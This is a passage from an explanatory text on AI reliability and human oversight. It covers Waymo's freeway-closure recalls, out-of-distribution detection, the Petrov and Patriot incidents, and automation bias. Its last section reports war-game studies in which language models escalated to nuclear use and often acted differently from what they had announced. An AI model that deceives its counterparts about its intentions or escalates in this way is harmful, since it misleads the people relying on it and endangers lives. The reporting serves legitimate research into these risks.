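At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described other changes, including a system for deciding which problems to handle first, more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents. KQED reports that the company could not say how many people it had added for surges. Waymo also would not commit to connecting its software directly to the city's messages about areas to avoid. On 20 December, the city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the crews.

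### California's 30-second rule

According to KQED, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest call during the blackout lasted more than 50 minutes.

The rule looks achievable. San Francisco's calls took up 156 minutes over about five hours, the equivalent of one dispatcher on the line about half the time, mostly on hold. A few people assigned only to these calls could probably have answered them quickly, even while thousands of routine requests waited. Other callers would add to the load, but emergency crews will always make far fewer calls than a large fleet of cars.

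However, answering calls quickly does not always get the car moved quickly. In the ambulance's case, staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and at 5:55 were still asking when a field team would arrive, so an answer within 30 seconds would have shortened the phone call but not necessarily the delay. Firefighters told the March hearing that even when they get through, remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. The problem also occurs without a blackout. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

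SFMTA wants California to require companies to have emergency plans that become more demanding as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with local agencies, on the road if necessary. A road exercise could measure how long it takes to clear a street when many cars stop at once. Waymo would then have to show that it has enough people to retrieve the cars as well as answer the phone.

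## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes, and the limits of detecting unfamiliar scenes

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Many of them kept going, apparently because their software mistook closed lanes for open ones, whereas during the San Francisco blackout Waymo's cars had stopped and requested help. Software that detects unfamiliar scenes is not yet a reliable remedy, because the detectors that researchers have built so far miss many such scenes and would raise thousands of false alarms for every real one.

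### From Phoenix ramps to a statewide ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The best source on the first incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo reported the autumn incidents in a second filing, 26E086. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describe the second filing.

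| Date in 2026 | Incident or decision | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. | Restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 cars. | Installs new software on all of them by 29 June |
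| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes. | Limits where its cars may drive, on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a coned-off construction zone. | Adds further limits on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. | Stops freeway rides in its other markets too |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars. | Keeps them off freeways while it works on a remedy |

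Both recalls concern software, so the cars could stay in service on city streets.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the cars began returning on 29 July, first in Phoenix. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

In May, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home to San Francisco sped up inside a construction zone, and police chased it. Slade told CBS San Francisco that the car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

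The most widely seen incident involved a traffic break rather than construction. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back.

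Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California. The first time he saw an officer swerving with lights on, he was confused, but he assumed the officer probably wanted traffic to slow down, so he did. Human drivers can often work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation this way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV could restrict part of a company's service without suspending the rest, under rules it had adopted in April. Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

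### When three cars entered the Burlingame closure

The DMV's order also cites three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, but reports disagree about the date. A DMV spokesman said it happened on 5 November, the day before the traffic break, according to Kelety's Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the same date. Waymo's own filing, however, lists three cars entering a construction zone on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the incident "last week", which fits the 9th better, but it dates the traffic break on the 6th just as loosely.

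The 5th is the better-supported date because it is the only exact date anyone has given for Burlingame by name, and it comes from the agency that issued the order. The Burlingame cars would then be among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November, and the three on the 9th would be a separate group. If the spokesman was mistaken, the Burlingame cars were the three from the 9th. Either way, Waymo's total is 11, and three cars entered a closed zone after the company tightened its limits on 6 November.

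### Why the first fix did not hold

Waymo told NHTSA that in the spring incidents its cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second problem might recognise the cones and still swerve between two of them to avoid a merging truck.

The June software addressed both causes. It recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to give its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

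Several of these measures depend on the car first detecting that something is wrong. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to slow down. Lists of planned construction don't include a lane that the police closed five minutes ago. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may have done little for a car behind a traffic break.

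These gaps don't fully explain the incidents. The June software was supposed to handle cones, but according to Tiền Phong, the eight cars in October and early November failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a permanent remedy on 20 November.

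The fix may still have reduced the risk per mile. Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin in September, and the November recall also covered a newer generation of cars. Without mileage figures for both periods, the counts of 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn can't show whether the cars improved.

Each repair seems to have dealt mainly with the way cars had most recently entered closed lanes. Waymo improved its handling of announced closures in April, and in May its cars drove between cones. KataGo's developers had the same experience with ring attacks, as did Waymo when it tried to stop its cars from passing school buses. Waymo said it had repaired the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that police in Austin issued another citation afterwards. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that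 software update had failed, since most of the violations came after it.

### Cars that noticed a problem and still did the wrong thing

Better recognition would not have prevented every failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. One empty car had driven onto a flooded road in San Antonio, where the water swept it away.

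Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car had recognised the signal but did not keep following it once the officer was out of sight. A detector that examined only the current image would have found little unusual, because by then the intersection looked ordinary and empty.

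The worst case of this kind involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her and trapped her underneath. The car's software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) before it stopped again. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events in an investigation for Cruise. Cruise later lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

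Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, and it would have helped in the blackout, when stopped cars blocked the streets. But after this crash, the car should have stayed where it was. A detector might have flagged the collision as unlike anything in training, but the car would still have needed a fallback, and no single fallback is safe in both this crash and the blackout.

### Four ways to score an unfamiliar scene

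Most detectors for single inputs add a score to a classifier, a network that sorts images into known classes such as "open lane" and "closed lane". For an image *x*, the network computes a list of features, *z*, then uses them to compute a number *f*ₖ for each class *k*. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The table gives the formulas for four common detectors.

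| Detector | Score | Raises an alarm when the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxₖ exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ) | low |
| Distance in feature space | minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ) | high |
| Energy | −ln Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ) | high |
| Ensemble disagreement | *H*(average of all *p*ₘ) − average of all *H*(*p*ₘ) | high |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed the first as a simple starting point in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It treats the network's confidence in its top answer as a sign of familiarity. But softmax depends only on the differences between the *f* values, so with three classes, values of 10, 5 and 5 give the same top probability, 98.7%, as values of 5, 0 and 0.

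The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), is about −10 for the first image and −5 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar. The score is useful because networks tend to produce larger *f* values for images like those they trained on.

The distance method measures how far the image's features lie from the average features *μ*ₖ of the nearest class, without using the final answer. The matrix *C* describes how much each feature normally varies within a class. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 10, and the two vary independently, a difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the score if it is in the first feature but only 0.25 if it is in the second.

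An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network *m* outputs a list of probabilities *p*ₘ, and *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* ln *p* measures how evenly a list is spread across the possible answers. The ensemble's disagreement score is *H* of the average list minus the average *H* of the separate lists. If one network gives a probability of 1 that a lane is open and another gives a probability of 1 that it's closed, their average is 50:50 and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both give 50:50, the score is 0, because both rate the image as equally ambiguous. The score is also 0 if both give a probability of 1 to the same wrong answer. This can easily happen when the networks were trained on the same data, much as several Go programs all misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

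High confidence can also be a mathematical artefact. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, give their answers almost 100% confidence on inputs far enough from the training data in almost any direction. The networks' *f* values keep growing with distance, so these inputs can also get energy scores that indicate high familiarity.

### Strange images with a high probability

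A more direct approach is to train a density model on the familiar images. The model estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution, and the system raises an alarm when that likelihood is low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to photographs like those they had trained on, so an alarm for unlikely images would have missed the house numbers.

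A simplified calculation shows how an unfamiliar image can have a higher probability density than a familiar one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images these numbers vary independently around 0 (medium grey), following a normal distribution with variance 1. The natural logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical familiar image, but about 1,536 for an unfamiliar, lower-contrast image whose numbers have a variance of 0.5. The low-contrast image's log density is therefore about 768 higher, so its density is more than 10³³³ times as high.

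Even so, the familiar distribution would almost never produce a low-contrast image. Each such image has a high density, but images with normal contrast are so much more numerous that they account for nearly all the probability. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the house-number result largely to the house-number images having similar average colours to the familiar images but less variation. For the same reason, a density model trained on busy streets might assign a very high density to an image of featureless fog.

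Checking whether an image's density is typical, rather than just high enough, helps with this example, but it fails for unfamiliar images whose density falls within the usual range.

### What a detector cannot learn from familiar examples

Any of these detectors could be improved, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can work everywhere. They call detection learnable in a range of problems if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the lowest error its available rules allow for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in that range.

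Suppose that a share *α* of future inputs is unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires the following condition:

lowest overall error = (1 − *α*) × lowest error on familiar inputs + *α* × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

The two errors on the right can come from different rules. A rule that never raises an alarm makes no errors on familiar inputs, apart from misclassifying them, and one that always raises an alarm makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs. The condition therefore holds only if a single rule does almost perfectly on both.

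No such rule exists if the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. A cone at the edge of a lane may be left over from last night's work or may be the first of a new closure. If the two images are identical, any rule gets one of them wrong. The best choice depends on how common new closures are, which can't be learned from the familiar examples.

Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), no algorithm succeeds on every problem in the range they consider. A finite VC dimension was one of the conditions that made learning possible in the proofs about asking for help, but in those proofs a mentor could answer questions about new situations. The detector here never receives a labelled unfamiliar example.

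The impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle a very broad range of unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues also find narrower conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the available rules are flexible enough. In practice, an engineer has a better chance of building a detector for unusual lane closures than one for anything unusual.

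### How detectors perform on benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares dozens of methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures. One test used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers measured AUROC, which here shows how well a detector separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

The best method that required no retraining reached about 96% on pictures very different from the training set, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 78% on objects that resembled the known classes without belonging to any of them. By the end of that year, Xu, Chen and colleagues had raised the second figure to about 84% by changing how the classifier was trained (*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*).

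We can convert these figures into detection rates by assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold produces false alarms on 5% of familiar pictures, a detector with an AUROC of 96% catches about 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 78% catches about 29%. Catching 95% would require an AUROC of about 99%.

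A lane closed with cones looks a lot like an open lane next to some cones, so the 78% is probably the more relevant figure for freeways. But photographs of single objects are a poor substitute for driving, because a car has several cameras and other sensors and records the same scene many times as it approaches.

### One real alarm in 5,300

Even a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes with 5% false alarms would be hard to use if such scenes are rare. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is novel. Out of ten million scenes, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,999,900, which is 499,995 alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

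95 / (95 + 499,995) ≈ 0.00019

About one in 5,300 of these alarms is real, so a person checking them would soon learn to dismiss them.

Suppose the scene around a car changes every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. The detector would raise about 18 false alarms an hour, while the car would encounter a novel scene about once every 278 hours. A thousand cars would send 18,000 false alarms an hour. The 70 remote staff that Waymo had on duty in February could answer 2,100 an hour at two minutes each. If the detector sent every alarm to a person, even an ordinary day would produce a queue like the one during the blackout.

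For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 scenes, with the detection rate still at 95%. If two detectors had to agree and their errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25% and the detection rate to about 90%, but still only one alarm in 278 would be real. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both detectors examine the same camera image.

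Information about the location can help far more. Near a reported construction site, perhaps one scene in 100 is unusual. The same detector would then be right about once in six alarms. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, says road agencies are already working to feed construction data into exchanges that connect directly to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Such data would help with planned work but not with a traffic break that begins without notice. The Highway Patrol and Waymo did not communicate about the one on Interstate 280.

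Many false alarms are also tolerable if the response to each one is mild enough. Waymo's cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and they can do this without asking a person. But a car that slows 18 times an hour for no reason would annoy its passengers, and on a freeway it might cause a crash behind it. Easing off the accelerator for a weak alarm and braking only for a strong one would reduce that risk.

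### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a safety standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system works as designed and still causes harm, such as when a sensor works but its software mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Broken sensors fall under a different standard, ISO 26262.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, engineers identify what triggers the problem, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test the result. They search for unknown hazards with methods such as long test drives, randomly varied simulations and analysis of incidents on the road, then address the ones they find in the same way.

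ISO 21448 requires engineers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and to keep monitoring the cars once they are on the road. It does not require them to find every hazard. The argument is weakest for unknown hazards, because engineers cannot list the scenarios they missed. They can at least track how often new types of problem turn up, as Li and colleagues did with coding agents.

Closed lanes were a known hazard for Waymo well before 2026. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that six of its cars got stuck at a closed road by a freeway ramp in San Francisco in April 2024. The first had pulled over in an area blocked by cones because its only other route was the freeway, where Waymo's cars still needed a human driver. Other cars followed it, some with people at the wheel.

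Some kinds of lane closure were apparently unfamiliar, even though closed lanes in general were a familiar hazard. Engineers can't rely on ISO 21448 to decide how finely to divide a hazard. If they treat all closures as one scenario, they may declare it solved after testing a few cone layouts, but if they count every combination of cones, vehicles, lighting and traffic separately, they will never finish testing.

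### Fewer serious crashes, and the rare situations an average hides

Waymo mainly answers its critics by citing its overall safety record. According to Potter, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. In June it claimed 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported. Waymo also stresses that the 11 incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries.

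If the comparison with human drivers is fair, these figures matter a lot, because they already include unusual situations as often as the cars met them. Taking the cars off all roads in response to the freeway incidents would probably cause more injuries, since many passengers would switch to cars with human drivers.

An average crash rate is very little evidence about the risk in any one rare situation, though. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed lane, and that a Waymo car is 1,000 times as likely to have a serious crash on that mile as a human driver is on an average mile. Closed lanes would then add 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the human crash rate to Waymo's. A 95% reduction in serious crashes would become a 94% reduction, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance. Even if the risk in closed lanes were 5,000 times the human average, the overall reduction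 could still be 95%, provided that all of Waymo's serious crashes happened in closed lanes.

None of the 11 incidents involved a collision, which is somewhat reassuring. But with so few incidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision in each is still about 24%, or higher if several cars entered the same closure.

Waymo's record may also come mostly from city streets, since it opened its freeway service to passengers only in November 2025 and suspended it for part of 2026. Cars drive more slowly on city streets, and stopping is usually safer, so a low crash rate on San Francisco's streets is weak evidence about what happens when a car enters a construction zone at freeway speed.

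A car in a closed lane mainly endangers the people working there, but an average over all miles mostly reflects the risk to passengers and other road users. Workers could face a higher risk than before even if total injuries fell. The DMV said it imposed the ban because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present.

The freeway ban doesn't affect city service, so it keeps most of the benefit that Waymo claims. But trips on surface streets take longer, and some passengers will choose a human driver on the freeway instead. To end the ban, Waymo needs evidence of how its cars handle closures in particular. If they encountered 300 independently chosen closures without entering a closed lane, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate would be about 1%, provided that future closures resemble those 300.

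## Missile warnings, air defence and simulated nuclear crises

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to design and test warning systems on imagined ones, whereas a robotaxi company can learn from every closed lane its cars encounter. Officers may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In September 1983, a Soviet officer rightly rejected his computer's warning of an attack. In 2003, crews operating the American Patriot air defence system, who had learned to trust its software, shot down two friendly aircraft. Researchers have since put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers, and the models escalated readily.

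### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983. An alarm went off shortly after midnight, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

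According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the computer first reported one missile launch from US territory. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* gives the total as five.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Ground radar showed nothing either, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. That was weak evidence at first, because radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later. Petrov didn't know why the computer was reporting launches, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

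He later explained that a surprise attack had seemed unlikely even at such a tense time, and that the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was new and had raised false alarms before.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 10,000, and only one attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles. A real attack this small would occur on one night in 500,000. If the system produced similar false alarms on one night in 100, a false alarm would have been 5,000 times as likely as a real one. But if it produced them on only one night in a million, a real attack would have been twice as likely as a false alarm. Petrov's low opinion of the equipment helped him, because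 a false alarm from a more reliable system would have been harder to reject.

The supposed missiles were sunlight glinting off cloud tops, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov was reprimanded for gaps in his logbook.

### A system that could afford to wait

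According to Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. The project says the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, wrongly assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles as soon as its warning system detected an attack.

Podvig describes the steps between an alarm and a launch. The first alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. If the officers there had believed it, they would have set up a conference call with the country's leaders. The leaders could then have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but would not have launched any missiles. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone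 ordered a launch.

He therefore considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Higher command centres would probably have recognised the error without Petrov, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. His argument is convincing about the procedure but less so about what frightened leaders would have done, because the system technically allowed them to launch on a warning alone, and almost no documents about such incidents are available.

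Soviet leaders could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document which estimated that only 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Patriot batteries use radar to track objects in the air and fire missiles at those they identify as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 batteries, mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that it stopped eight and probably the ninth.

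Patriot units also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements were friendly fire, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare. At the same rate per sortie, a war with 900 enemy missiles and 400 friendly flights would produce about 0.02 mistaken shootdowns.

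The Defense Science Board makes a similar point about Patriot's design. The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a person might be too slow to approve each shot. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so the design didn't fit the conditions well, a mismatch that machine learning researchers would call a distribution shift.

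Automation was only part of the problem. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between Patriot and other radars were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board warned that the incidents involved long chains of failures and there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

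According to a psychologist who had followed Patriot since the late 1970s, whose account was published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), the system already had a semi-automatic mode in which the computer supported decisions but an operator remained closely involved. Automatic mode was a much larger step away from earlier air defence systems.

Petrov's position was in some ways easier than a Patriot crew's. He had a second source of evidence, and his job was to report an assessment, not to fire. A Patriot crew could have died within minutes if it hesitated over a real missile.

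### What carries over from software that did not learn

Engineers wrote the rules that the Soviet satellite system and Patriot used to classify signals, so neither had a training distribution in the strict sense. Having written rules also made errors easier to find afterwards. A commission could trace the 1983 alarm to the way the software handled light, but engineers often can't find an equally clear explanation for a neural network's error.

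The designers of both systems had to make assumptions about what the systems would encounter, and the systems failed when those assumptions didn't hold. One classified sunlit clouds as missile launches, and the other classified friendly aircraft as missiles. A learning system can fail in the same way, with the added difficulty that nobody wrote down its assumptions.

The overseers' difficulties also carry over, because they depend mostly on how much practice, time and information people have.

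### Why people supervise worst when something new happens

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with those they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

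Monitoring is also a poor substitute for doing the task. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so most crews probably got little practice with real targets.

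People who only monitor a system also tend to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a briefing by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, says that people have less situation awareness when they work with automation or AI, and so perform worse when they have to take over. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot may have to work out the aircraft's speed and recent behaviour while also dealing with the fault, whereas a pilot who has been flying by hand already knows them. People who supervise AI agents through long tasks face a similar problem.

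Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish handover from error detection. Handover begins once someone knows that the system has failed or reached its limits. In error detection, a person has to decide whether to override a system that is still running. A Patriot crew had this harder task, with an error that looked on screen like an ordinary threat. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

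Regular drills with simulated software errors could give crews some of the missing practice. But drills can also cause false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit showed a visiting party official a simulated Chinese missile attack without warning his superiors. According to Podvig, the alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

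### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could receive advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

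If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introduction to AI could make operators worse at supervising it than no introduction at all. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the experiment is better evidence that knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained crew would follow bad advice.

Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still misled experts on many scans they would probably have judged correctly.

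People don't always accept a machine's output, though. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one, a division's command centre, obeyed, and the others recognised the order as an error. Soviet operators generally regarded their warning systems as unreliable, so they had good reason to question a strange message. If engineers make such systems more reliable, operators will stop distrusting them, so engineers also need to give operators another way to check an alarm.

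### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

Researchers have also tested how language models behave as leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

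Payne ran a longer simulation with the newer models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

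In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher. The table breaks the results down by model and shows how often each model's action matched its announced intention.

| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Reached full nuclear war | Action matched announcement | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
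| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure probably overstates how often a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon, because it also counts two threats that Payne ranked above a limited nuclear strike. One of these is a demand for surrender backed by missiles aimed at cities.

Random accidents also raised some actions by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen a lower step. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident. At 10%, a country that takes seven such actions has a 52% chance of at least one, so accidents can easily push even a model with a firm limit past it.

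No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground to the opponent. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did about 7% of the time. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated nuclear weapons as a means to an end. In one game, Gemini wrote that crossing the nuclear threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". GPT-5.2 was more cautious but still carried out strikes, which it described as limited to military targets. This written reasoning may not show the true cause of a decision. Payne points out that in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often explained that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

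### A good record before the final turns

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, its highest action typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its appearances in those games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline.

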